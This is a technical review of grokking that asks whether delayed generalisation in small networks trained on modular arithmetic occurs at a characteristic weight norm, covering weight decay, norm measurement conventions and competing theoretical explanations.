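# Whether grokking happens at a universal weight norm

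## Grokking, weight decay and the threshold hypothesis

Grokking is the late, often sudden onset of generalisation in a neural network that fitted its training data long before. For most of training, the network gets every training example right but fails on most unseen examples. Then its accuracy on unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%, with no change to the data or the settings. One explanation involves the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the network's parameters (it is the square root of the sum of their squares). The threshold hypothesis is that grokking happens when the weight norm falls to a characteristic value. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, that value is the same for every architecture, activation function and strength of regularisation.

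Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small network on some of the cells in tables of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations, and tested whether it could fill in the rest. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table given, the network reached close to perfect accuracy on the given cells in under 1,000 training steps but took close to a million to reach the same level on the blank cells.

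### The modular addition task

Most later work uses addition modulo p, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. For example, 50 + 60 modulo 97 is 13. The sums of all pairs form a p × p table, which has 9,409 cells when p = 97. The experimenter trains the network on a random subset of the cells and tests it on the rest. The network receives the two numbers as bare symbols, with no indication that 50 comes after 49. It can memorise the training cells one by one, but it can fill in the whole table correctly only if it learns the table's structure.

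A run in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) shows the usual course of events. Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer network on 1,882 of the 9,409 cells and tested it on the other 7,527. By step 1,000 the network had every training cell right. Its test accuracy stayed at about 20% for thousands more steps, then rose sharply and passed 99% at step 33,000. The memorisation step is the first step at which training accuracy passes a set level, here 99%. The grokking step is the first at which test accuracy passes a set level of 90% to 99%, depending on the study. The grokking delay is the gap between the two, which was 32,000 steps in this run.

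Manir and Rupa describe the 20% plateau as near chance, although a blind guess among 97 answers succeeds about 1% of the time. Accuracy is higher than that because the network first adds the internal codes of the two symbols, so it must give the same answer for (a, b) as for (b, a). About a fifth of the test cells have their mirror image in the training set, and a network that had only memorised its training cells would get those right.

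The timing varies a good deal. When the same network was trained on the same data from four other random starting points, three runs had delays of 20,000, 26,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fourth did not grok within 400,000 steps. A threshold is appealing partly because it might explain this spread. The runs would all grok at the same critical norm but take different amounts of time to reach it.

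### Parameters, optimisers and weight decay

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. Manir and Rupa's network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, adds a constant to each result and applies an activation function. Without activation functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, GELU is a smooth function of similar shape, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. With 256 units per layer, the network has roughly 180,000 parameters for its 1,882 training cells, which gives it ample capacity to memorise them. It outputs a score for each of the 97 possible answers and chooses the one with the highest score.

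The other common architecture in this literature is the transformer, which treats the two symbols as a short sequence. In its attention layers, each position combines information from the others in proportions that depend on their content.

Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives high probability to the right answers. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step the opposite way. With weight decay the update of the parameters θ is

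θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at every step. AdamW keeps that factor and changes the other term:

θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ − η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives each parameter a step of roughly similar size, however small its gradient. The same λ therefore has a different effect under each optimiser, and Manir and Rupa use a default of 0.002 for SGD but 1.0 for AdamW.

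Weight decay strongly affects the grokking delay. When Manir and Rupa varied λ in a four-layer MLP trained with SGD, the mean delay fell from 220,000 steps at λ = 0.0001 to about 25,000 at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.00001, no run grokked within 400,000 steps, and at λ = 0.002, none could fit the training data.

Weight decay matters so late in training because it shrinks the weights by a factor that does not depend on the loss. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains that a network that has fitted its training data sits in a valley of solutions along which the gradient is almost zero. Without regularisation the network would stay where it is, but weight decay moves it along the valley towards smaller weights.

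Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, makes this exact for models that are linear in their parameters. Some directions in parameter space leave every training prediction unchanged, so only weight decay acts along them, and the component of the weights in those directions shrinks exponentially. If the optimiser carries over a fraction β of each previous step (momentum), this component falls by a factor of about 2.7 every (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps when the decay is included in the momentum, and every 1/(ηλ) steps when it is applied separately. For Manir and Rupa's settings, η = 0.01, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.9, these intervals are 5,000 and 50,000 steps. Real networks are not linear in their parameters, but in Kim's own test on modular addition, the grokking delay closely followed the predicted scaling.

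In Kim's analysis, some of the directions that leave the training predictions unchanged also leave all other predictions unchanged. Weight in those directions adds to the norm without affecting generalisation, so the total norm used by the threshold hypothesis is at best a rough measure of the weight that does affect it. The experiments in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) are consistent with this. Several learning rules that depart from the true gradient fitted the modular addition training data but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 passes through it. Across nine configurations with three runs each, the amount of weight left in directions that don't affect the training predictions separated these failed runs from those that generalised, with no overlap. This is a correlation at the end of training, but it concerns one component of the weights, whereas the threshold hypothesis concerns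 their total norm.

The training loss may not be near zero even when every training cell is correct, because a cell counts as correct as soon as the right score is the highest, whatever the margin. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that such a network can have any cross-entropy between zero and log p, which is about 4.6 for p = 97. Under weight decay, the loss can level off at a positive value. In 20 runs with p = 31, they followed a stretch of training over which the loss varied by less than 8% while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't show that a network has stopped changing, although their optimiser helps to keep the weights moving by taking steps of fixed length however small the gradient.

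### Four versions of the hypothesis

The idea of a characteristic norm goes back to Liu and colleagues. In their picture, the solutions that generalise lie close to a sphere of a certain radius in parameter space, and those that merely memorise fill the region outside it. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, put this formally as a shell of norms inside which networks that fit the training data have, on average, a far lower loss on new data than those outside. Manir and Rupa then set out to test for a "universal weight norm threshold". That phrase can cover four claims:

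- (a) One number holds for all networks.
- (b) One number holds for each family of networks, for example for each width or each task.
- (c) The number is a ratio. Grokking comes when the norm has fallen to a fixed fraction of its value at the memorisation step.
- (d) The norm is a gate. Generalisation cannot happen until the norm has come down to a certain value.

Two networks that grok at clearly different norms, measured in the same way, would be enough to refute (a). The closest studies don't show such a pair. Liu and colleagues argue that the radius of the sphere is larger for a network with a poor internal representation of the task than for one with a good representation. Manir and Rupa find a common value of about 0.022, as a root mean square over the parameters, but their five networks all have the same width, and they attribute the value to width.

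That makes theirs a case of (b), which is testable only if the family is defined before anyone measures the norm. Otherwise, any exception can be assigned to a new family. The test is to vary something that should not matter and see whether the norm at grokking shifts by more than it does between random seeds. For Manir and Rupa, architecture, activation function and optimiser should not matter. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines the family more narrowly, with architecture, optimiser, task size and weight decay (λ) all fixed. Within that family, the norm at grokking had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 1–2% over a twofold range of training data. If changing λ alone shifts the norm, that would count against Manir and Rupa's family but not the narrower one.

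*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) explicitly conjectures version (c), with a ratio between 0.3 and 0.5. The evidence is 14 runs of a two-hidden-layer MLP, with a median ratio of 0.42 and the middle half of the runs between 0.31 and 0.54, so about a quarter of the runs lie above the conjectured range. Ratios that settle at different values for different tasks or architectures would refute (c), as would a network that groks with a larger norm than it had at memorisation. A weaker form of the claim may hold within a single architecture family. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found the ratio of squared norms fairly stable within one architecture, with a coefficient of variation of about 14% for a one-layer transformer.

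The same first-passage theory includes a form of (d). The squared norm must shrink to a threshold that depends on the architecture, but the weights must also turn far enough from their direction at memorisation, which makes the norm condition "necessary but not sufficient". A single network that generalises while its norm stays above the threshold would refute (d). A network that stays above the threshold and has not generalised when the experiment stops is weaker evidence, because it may only have needed more steps.

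*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proves a related but narrower theorem than (d). Under assumptions about the training dynamics, generalisation can lag behind memorisation only if the weight norm is higher at memorisation than after grokking. The theorem places no condition on generalisation itself, so a network that generalises at once is consistent with it.

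### Regularity, necessity, sufficiency and cause

A regular norm at the transition means only that the values recorded at the grokking step are close together. Weight decay can produce that without any threshold. In Manir and Rupa's runs, the norm drops fast and then levels off, and grokking occurs near the bottom of the drop. Once the norm is nearly level, any event will occur at about the same norm, whether it happens at step 30,000 or step 200,000.

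Necessity is a stronger claim, and a single exception would refute it. Whether grokking needs weight decay is a separate question, on which Bertolotti and Cazzola found the literature divided. Power and colleagues are often cited on this question, and *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) cites them as having shown that weight decay is necessary. They did find that weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other interventions, but according to the appendix to their paper, the famous division run used Adam with no weight decay. Delayed generalisation can also persist without decay in the statistical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026). These results don't show how the norm behaved without weight decay, since gradient steps change it as well.

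A particular weight norm is not sufficient for generalisation on its own, because random parameters can be scaled to any norm. A more plausible claim is that a network that has fitted its training data will generalise once its norm is right. But in a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies all the output scores by a common factor, which leaves every answer unchanged. A smaller norm can therefore help only by affecting subsequent training. Minegishi and colleagues tested one form of the claim. They extracted a subnetwork from a network that had grokked, reset its weights to their initial values and trained it again. It generalised with little delay, while full networks with the same initial norm generalised no faster than usual. The result is evidence against the idea that small initial weights speed up generalisation, but the experiment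 matched norms only at the start of training, so it does not show what a small norm does later.

To show that the norm affects grokking, an experiment has to change the norm itself. Changing λ isn't enough, because weight decay changes the norm and also moves the weights along Kim's silent directions. Truong, Doan and colleagues held the norm fixed at chosen values and found that higher values delayed grokking, but that networks grokked at norms both above and below the usual one. They conclude that the norm controls the timing and that there is "no single norm that grokking requires".

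## How the parameter norm is measured during training

Recording the weight norm adds only one number per logged step, as Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) point out in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation…*. But "weight norm" can refer to several different quantities, and grokking studies also differ in which parameters they count, how often they take measurements, and what accuracy they count as grokking. Two published norms may therefore need conversion before they can be compared.

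### Definitions and conversions

For a network with N parameters θ₁, …, θ_N, the total norm is

‖θ‖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_N²)

The RMS norm gives the typical size of a single parameter:

RMS norm = ‖θ‖ / √N, so total norm = RMS norm × √N

Networks of different sizes can therefore agree on one measure and differ on the other. Manir and Rupa report a common RMS norm of 0.022, which is a total norm of about 24 in their MLP with 1.15 million parameters and about 40 in their transformer with 3.25 million. Truong, Doan and colleagues record a total norm of 67 at the grokking step for addition modulo 97. Their count of about 103,000 weights gives an RMS norm of 0.21, nearly ten times Manir and Rupa's value. Differences in measurement are far too small to explain that gap. The gap is evidence against a single norm for all networks, but not against the narrower versions of the hypothesis, because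 the two studies use networks of different sizes and different training settings.

Liu and colleagues measure the norm relative to initialisation, α = ‖θ‖ / ‖θ₀‖, where ‖θ₀‖ is the norm under the standard random initialisation. The number of parameters cancels, so total and RMS norms give the same α. However, α depends on how the software draws the initial weights.

Kataria divides by the norm at the memorisation step, as does *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026). The resulting ratio therefore depends on when the network memorises. Truong, Truong and colleagues did ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Nine networks memorised at step 800, with a total norm of about 62, and the tenth memorised at step 1,200, with a norm of about 47. If all ten ended at the same norm, the tenth run's ratio would be 31% higher than the others'.

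Truong, Truong and colleagues work with the squared norm, V = ‖θ‖². Squaring turns Kataria's median ratio of 0.42 into 0.18 and roughly doubles a small coefficient of variation. It also changes rates of decay. In the ten runs, the distance between V and its floor shrank by a factor of 0.9986 per step. They compare this with 1 − ηλ = 0.999 and conclude that AdamW contracts the norm about 40% faster than the nominal rate. But 0.999 is the factor for each weight. The factor for the squared norm is 0.999², or about 0.998, so the contraction was about 30% slower than weight decay alone would produce.

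Norms of single layers add up in squares. For an embedding table E (the table of internal codes for the input symbols) and two weight matrices W₁ and W₂,

‖θ‖² = ‖E‖² + ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²

The total norm can stay constant while one layer shrinks and another grows. In experiments by Truong, Doan and colleagues, the layers' shares of the norm shifted by up to about 0.06 during training, even when the total was held fixed. Some studies track only one layer. Thilak and colleagues, cited by Karlov and Kravatskiy, saw spikes in the training loss as the final layer's norm levelled off after rapid growth. In networks with LayerNorm, the norm of one layer can be more informative than the total.

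### Parameter counts and initial norms in Manir and Rupa's networks

Manir and Rupa's MLPs have an embedding table with one row for each of the 97 numbers, two or four hidden layers, and an output layer. Their starting norms can be reproduced by assuming the default initialization in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. PyTorch draws each entry of an embedding table from a normal distribution with variance 1. In a layer with n inputs, it draws each weight and bias uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). The expected squared norm of each part is its number of parameters multiplied by their variance.

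| Part of the network | Parameters (width 256, depth 2) | Initial squared norm | Parameters (width 512, depth 4) | Initial squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 24,832 | 24,832 | 49,664 | 49,664 |
| Hidden layers | 131,584 | 171 | 1,050,624 | 684 |
| Output layer | 24,929 | 32 | 49,761 | 32 |
| Whole network | 181,345 | 25,035 | 1,150,049 | 50,380 |

The initial RMS norms are then √(25,035 / 181,345) = 0.372 and √(50,380 / 1,150,049) = 0.209, the same values that Manir and Rupa report. The embedding table holds 14% of the parameters in the smaller network and 4% in the larger one, but accounts for about 99% of the squared norm in both.

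The norm therefore falls early in training almost entirely because the embedding weights shrink. By the grokking step, the squared norm of the larger GELU network had dropped to about 600, which is less than its other layers had at the start. At least 98% of the drop must have come from the embeddings. A different initialization rule for the embeddings would have produced a very different norm curve, even with the same network and task.

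The transformer has about 3.25 million parameters, most of them in its attention and feedforward layers. The same defaults predict an initial RMS norm of about 0.128. Manir and Rupa report 0.126 for the run with λ = 1 and 0.120 for the run with λ = 5. Weight decay cannot affect the norm before training begins, and random variation between initialisations would be well under 1%. The most likely explanation is that the first reading was taken after a dozen or so training steps. Over 12 steps, the stronger decay would remove about 5% more of the norm, which is roughly the difference between the two reported values.

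### Parameters counted, logging intervals and accuracy levels

| Study | Form of the norm | Parameters counted | Interval between readings | Test accuracy at the grokking step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa | RMS | all | 2,000 steps | 99% |
| Truong, Doan and colleagues | total | weight matrices only | grows geometrically | 90% |
| Kataria | ratio to the norm at memorisation | all | 100 steps | 95% |
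| Lin and Wang | ratio to the norm at memorisation | all except biases | 25 steps | 90% or 95% |

Leaving out the biases makes little difference to the norm at the start of training. The 609 biases in Manir and Rupa's smaller MLP contribute less than 1 to an initial squared norm of about 25,000. Leaving out the gains in LayerNorm layers can matter much more. A gain is a trainable factor that multiplies an activation after the layer has rescaled it, and it normally starts at 1. The transformer has 1,024 gains, so they add 1,024 to a squared norm that starts above 50,000. By the grokking step of the run with λ = 5, the squared norm of the whole network was only about 830, so the gains must have shrunk too. Many training scripts exempt gains from weight decay, and in such a script the gains alone could have exceeded that total.

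If the norm is still falling when the network crosses the accuracy level, the first reading after the crossing is too low, and a longer interval between readings can make the error larger. In Manir and Rupa's transformer with λ = 1, a weight subject only to decay shrinks by a factor of about 7 in 2,000 steps. The total norm falls more slowly, because the gradient of the loss keeps rebuilding the weights that the network needs. A geometric grid, on which the interval grows in proportion to the step number, gives the same relative precision for early and late events. Even Kataria's 100-step interval is coarse for the fastest runs in that study, where the grokking delay was also 100 steps.

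Truong, Doan and colleagues found that raising the accuracy level used to define grokking from 80% to 95% lowered the norm at grokking from 55.0 to 54.2 for p = 59 (1.5%), and from 68.0 to 66.4 for p = 97 (2.4%), although the paper describes these shifts as less than 2%. The effect is small because accuracy rises steeply during the transition while the norm changes slowly.

The check does not extend to the 99% level that Manir and Rupa use. In their best-documented run, test accuracy settled at about 99.35%, which is only about 26 of the 7,527 test cells above that level. A level this close to the final accuracy can place the grokking step well after the main jump in accuracy, and random variation between runs can determine whether a network reaches it at all. When Kataria raised the level from 85% to 99%, the number of runs that counted as grokked fell from 301 to 287.

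### Usual trajectories and the plateau problem

The parameter norm in Manir and Rupa's runs drops fast and then levels off. Their first measurement after the start is at step 2,000, so the log would not show any brief rise before then.

Other studies do find an early rise in the norm. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Its norm rose while it was fitting the training data, peaked during overfitting, and fell below its initial value as the network generalised. Truong, Doan and colleagues found that the norm peaked near step 340 and then fell over a long period, during which the network grokked. They drew the initial weights at a scale of 1/√n, which for p = 59 implies a starting norm of roughly 20. The norm was about 55 when the network grokked, still far above its initial value. The norm at grokking, divided by the initial norm, can therefore be below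 1 in one study and well above 1 in another, even though both networks grok while the norm is falling from a peak.

The norm usually declines after memorisation. Kataria found a steady fall in all 14 runs with a substantial grokking delay. However, *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports that networks trained without weight decay grokked while their norm rose continuously.

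Truong, Truong and colleagues fitted the decline of the squared norm with

V(t) = A ρᵗ + C

where t counts steps from memorisation, C is the floor that V approaches, and ρ is the factor by which the distance to the floor shrinks at each step. The curve puts numbers on the problem that any event on a plateau falls at nearly the same norm. For a group of similar runs, the spread in the recorded norm is roughly the slope of the norm curve multiplied by the spread in the grokking steps, and on a plateau the slope is close to zero.

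Suppose that the squared norm V starts at 3,900 and decays towards a floor of 300, with the gap multiplied by ρ = 0.9986 at each step. These values are close to those that Truong, Truong and colleagues report. The total norm would be 17.4 at 5,000 steps after memorisation and 17.3 at 50,000 steps, so events at very different times would occur at nearly the same norm. A plateau could also explain why Manir and Rupa's ReLU and GELU networks grokked at nearly equal norms after 180,000 and 26,000 steps, respectively.

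The norm is more informative earlier on the curve. The networks that Truong, Truong and colleagues trained grokked on average about 1,000 steps after memorisation. At that point on the illustrative curve, a further delay of 200 steps would lower the total norm by about 10%. If norms at grokking clustered closely in such runs while the timing varied, that would be evidence for a threshold. A useful control would be to record the norm at an unrelated moment, such as half the grokking step, and check whether it clusters just as closely.

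Lin and Wang studied an extreme case, training a network to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity. In 30 runs, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation throughout a plateau of several thousand steps, because weight decay and the gradient of the loss roughly balanced. The norm began a sustained decline only around the time the test loss began to improve.

To find out whether the network was changing during the plateau, Lin and Wang saved its state at many points and resumed training from each one, raising or lowering the weight decay for 500 steps before restoring it. From early states, these changes shifted the grokking step in no consistent order. From later states, raising the weight decay reliably brought grokking forward and lowering it delayed grokking, and larger changes had larger effects. In one run, this pattern emerged 5,000 to 5,500 steps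 into training, when test accuracy was still at chance and the norm had not changed. The network reached 95% test accuracy more than 4,000 steps later.

Such long, flat plateaus are unusual. Only 105 of 1,000 runs on this task met the paper's criteria for a long delay followed by a sharp rise to high accuracy, and the 30 runs came from that group. In the paper's other two tasks, including modular addition, the norm fell more clearly before generalisation.

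### Equal norms and equal functions

Networks with the same norm can compute different functions because their weights can point in different directions. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can also change its norm without changing its function, because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for any positive number c. A neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v contributes v ReLU(u · x) to the output. Multiplying u by c and dividing v by c leaves this contribution the same but changes the neuron's squared norm from ‖u‖² + v² to c²‖u‖² + v²/c². With ‖u‖ = v = 1 and c = 10, the norm rises from about 1.4 to about 10.

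*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives the same identity for any two adjacent layers of a ReLU network, provided the first layer's biases are rescaled along with its weights. This rescaling can make the norm arbitrarily large. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) points out that rescaling can move the parameters arbitrarily far without changing the function.

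GELU and tanh lack this property, but Manir and Rupa's MLPs allow a similar rescaling with any activation function. There is no activation function between the embedding table and the first hidden layer, so dividing the embeddings and multiplying that layer's weights by the same factor leaves every output unchanged. In the four-layer MLP at initialisation, a factor of about 4.1 would lower the total norm from 224 to 80 and the RMS norm from 0.209 to 0.074. Much of the early fall in the norm could therefore happen without changing what the network computes.

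The objection is weaker for norms recorded late in training. For a given function, a ReLU neuron's norm is smallest when its incoming weights u and outgoing weight v are equally large. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the gradient of the loss leaves ‖u‖² − v² unchanged, while weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Long training therefore removes most of the surplus norm caused by this imbalance. AdamW does not follow this rule exactly, because it rescales the step for each parameter.

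*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling also affects how fast a neuron's incoming weights change direction relative to its outgoing weights. If the incoming weights become c times larger, their gradient becomes c times smaller, so under plain gradient descent they change direction c² times more slowly. Two networks that compute the same function at different norms can therefore learn at different speeds from then on.

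## Theories that predict a norm at which generalisation begins

In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation for why generalisation should depend on the weight norm under the threshold hypothesis. Their explanation is based on how the training loss and the test loss vary with the norm. Later theories also give weight decay a central role, but most do not predict a particular norm at which generalisation begins.

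### The L-shaped and U-shaped loss curves

Networks with the same norm can have very different losses. To plot loss against norm, Liu and colleagues define a reduced loss. Among all weight vectors of length w, they take the one with the lowest training loss:

θ*(w) = the θ with ‖θ‖ = w that minimises L_train(θ)

The reduced training loss at w is L_train(θ*(w)), and the reduced test loss is L_test(θ*(w)). To approximate θ*(w), they train the network as usual but rescale its weights to norm w after every step.

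In their simplest example, a small tanh network supplied 100 training and 100 test examples, and a second network of the same design learned to imitate it. As w increased, the reduced training loss fell to almost zero near the standard initial norm and stayed there, giving an L-shaped curve. The reduced test loss was lowest near the same norm and rose on both sides, giving a U-shaped curve. The norm at the bottom of the U is w_c, and the range of norms around it with low test loss is the "Goldilocks zone", a term from earlier work by Fort and Scherlis.

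A network that starts well above w_c quickly fits its training data. Weight decay then shrinks the norm from w₀ to about w₀e^(−γt) after t steps, where γ = ηλ. The norm reaches w_c when

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a fourfold fall in the norm takes about 1,390 steps.

The dependence on γ is well supported. In the imitation task, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not change. A one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 showed the same inverse relation over roughly two orders of magnitude. However, any process whose rate is proportional to the weight decay would produce this relation, so it is not evidence for a particular w_c. The formula also predicts an infinite delay without weight decay, but Liu and colleagues trained a network without it to predict a property of molecules,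 and the network still generalised late. They attribute this to implicit regularisation, a tendency of the training process itself to favour simpler solutions.

Nor is w_c a constant in this theory. If a network's internal codes for the numbers lie evenly spaced along a line, its remaining layers have to learn only about p different sums. If the codes are random, they have to learn about p² separate pairs, which takes larger weights. In a simplified model of addition, the norm first falls until the network can barely fit the training data with its current codes. After that, the norm and the codes change together along the boundary of what the network can fit, until the codes are good enough to generalise. The delay becomes

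t = (L + h tan φ) / γ

where L is the total fall in the logarithm of the norm, h is the improvement needed in the codes and φ is the angle between the boundary and the norm axis. More training data makes φ smaller and the delay shorter. The norm at grokking is then the norm that a network with good codes needs for its task.

The width of the zone also varies. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it grew with more training data and when cross-entropy replaced squared error. With cross-entropy, Liu and colleagues had to start from 100 times the standard norm to produce a clear delay in generalisation. They describe the U shape as "empirically common rather than provably universal".

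Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, raise a more basic objection. Many ReLU networks are homogeneous: multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies every output by c^H, where H is a fixed number such as the number of layers. This scaling doesn't change the network's answers, so such a network can give the same answers at ten times w_c as it can at w_c. The right-hand side of the U must therefore come from which solution training reaches at each norm, not from a limit on what networks with large norms can represent.

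### The delay law and its test on ten seeds

Truong, Truong and colleagues turn the decay argument into a theorem about the squared norm V = ‖θ‖², which they call the norm-separation delay law. The derivation has four steps:

1. On the set of parameters that fit the training data, the gradient is zero. One step of SGD then changes the expected value of V from V_t to (1 − ηλ)²V_t + η²σ², where σ² measures the noise from sampling the data.
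2. The main proof replaces the factor (1 − ηλ)² with the larger factor (1 − ηλ), which gives an upper bound on V.
3. If the noise is small, this bound falls from V_mem, the value at memorisation, to V_post, the value after grokking, in (1/ηλ) ln(V_mem/V_post) steps.
4. With the exact factor, the same fall takes half as long, which supplies a lower bound on the time.

Since V is the square of the norm, the theorem's lower bound on the delay is the same as Liu and colleagues' formula, and its upper bound is twice that.

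The theorem assumes that λ is above zero, that η is at most λ divided by a constant measuring how sharply the loss curves, and that the network reaches a high-norm fit. It also assumes that the outputs depend almost linearly on the parameters near such a fit. The paper's condition for near-linearity requires a width well above 2,000, but the networks in its experiments have a width of 128. Truong, Truong and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that exponential curves fit the decline of V almost perfectly. However, those curves describe the norm and do not test how the outputs depend on the parameters.

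The paper's most direct test of the formula used ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Each trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The formula gave a mean delay of 1,251 steps, and the measured mean was 1,000. Both V_mem and V_post came from these same runs, so the test checks how the quantities relate but does not predict the delay in advance.

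The agreement also depends on which rate goes into the formula. According to the paper, the predicted times use the contraction rate fitted to each run, about 0.0014 per step, but the published numbers match a rate of 2ηλ, or 0.002. With V_mem averaging 3,716 and V_post near 300, a rate of 0.002 gives about 1,260 steps, while 0.0014 gives about 1,800. In the paper's table of runs at seven moduli, which lists both norms, the predicted times match the 0.002 rate to within half a percent. The prediction that came within 25% therefore comes from Liu and colleagues' formula, and using the fitted rate gives a prediction about 80% too high.

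The formula does not explain the differences between the ten runs. The correlation between their predicted and measured delays was only about 0.02, although the measured delays are coarse, all being multiples of 200 steps. The run that memorised late had the shortest predicted delay, 988 steps, but its measured delay was exactly average. Across different moduli, where the norm ratio varies more, the correlation was 0.91.

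Truong, Truong and colleagues attribute the 25% gap to random fluctuations that bring the norm down early. But the fitted curves account for more than 99.8% of the variation in V in every run, so fluctuations of that size are unlikely. A simpler explanation is that the networks generalised before the norm reached V_post. On a curve that falls from 3,900 towards 300 at the fitted rate, V is still about 1,190 after 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a total norm of about 34, twice the final value of 17. On this reading, V_post is the value at which the norm settles, and generalisation begins well above it.

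### Whether the necessity theorem assumes its conclusion

According to the paper's necessity theorem, a grokking delay is possible only if V_mem is greater than V_post. The proof assumes the opposite, so that weight decay keeps V below V_post from memorisation onwards. Under this assumption, according to the proof, the network either already generalises or passes V_post without a detectable transition, so no delay can occur "under the norm-separation mechanism". This leaves open a delay with another cause, but the theorem is meant to rule out every delay.

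The proof also relies on an earlier assumption that the validation loss stays a fixed amount above its final value whenever V is clearly above V_post. This is version (d) of the threshold hypothesis, in which the norm acts as a gate. The assumption fails even in the paper's linear model. If a network answers every question correctly, doubling all its parameters doubles its scores and quadruples V, but its answers stay correct and its cross-entropy loss falls. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that a low norm is necessary for generalisation.

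The best evidence for the theorem comes from 15 runs on sparse parity, where the network has to decide whether three particular bits out of 20 to 40 have an odd sum. V was 1.6 to 2 times as large at the end of these runs as at memorisation, and there was no grokking delay. This fits the theorem, but the networks may have learned the rule before memorising was necessary.

### Circuit efficiency

The norm might also fall because the network has started to generalise. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores, and calls a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small parameter norm. Larger scores reduce the cross-entropy loss, while weight decay penalises larger parameters, so continued training strengthens more efficient circuits and weakens less efficient ones. Grokking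 follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but is learned more slowly.

Varma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of two fixed lookup tables, one that generalises and one that memorises, in which training adjusts the strength of each. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn, it gradually replaced the other and the total norm fell. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, generalisation was not delayed. The norm falls in this model because a mechanism that needs a smaller norm takes over, so a low norm at grokking would not show that the low norm caused it.

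The theory predicts a threshold in the amount of training data rather than in the weight norm. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, while a generalising circuit already handles it. In transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the norm needed to produce scores of a given size rose with the amount of data for memorising networks and stayed flat for generalising ones. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical amount of data. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had learned the whole addition table and training them further on a small part of it. With too little data, test accuracy fell to near zero, and the amount at which this happened was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. Weight decay can therefore destroy generalisation when memorising is more efficient.

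On this account, the norm after grokking depends on how large the scores are and how efficiently the circuit produces them. Weight decay affects the scores, and random seeds affect the efficiency, perhaps because networks trained from different seeds use different frequencies to represent the numbers. The amount of training data should matter little, which fits the nearly constant norms at grokking that Truong, Doan and colleagues found when they varied it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation relies on weight decay and is incomplete for networks that grok without it.

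### Early and late implicit biases

Lyu and colleagues derive a transition from the training process itself. Their networks start at αθ₀, where θ₀ is a fixed vector and α is a large number, and train with a small λ. At first, the weights shrink but hardly turn:

θ(t) ≈ αe^(−λt) θ₀

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. While the norm is large, a tiny change in the direction of the weights changes the outputs enough to fit the training data, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, known as a kernel predictor. As αe^(−λt) approaches 1, such tiny changes are no longer enough, and the network has to change its features. It then moves towards a solution that fits the data with the smallest norm or, in classification, one that separates the classes by the widest margin for its norm. The network groks if the kernel predictor generalises badly and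 the later solution generalises well.

The transition comes near t = (1/λ) ln α. Substituting this into the formula for θ(t) gives θ₀, so the norm at the transition should be roughly ‖θ₀‖, whatever the values of α and λ. This is the closest any of these theories comes to a fixed critical norm. But ‖θ₀‖ depends on the network's size and initialisation scheme. The theorem also places the transition only between (1 − c) ln α/λ and (1 + c) ln α/λ, for any small fixed c, in the limit of very large α. For α = 100 and c = 0.1, that range corresponds to norms between about 0.63 and 1.6 times ‖θ₀‖.

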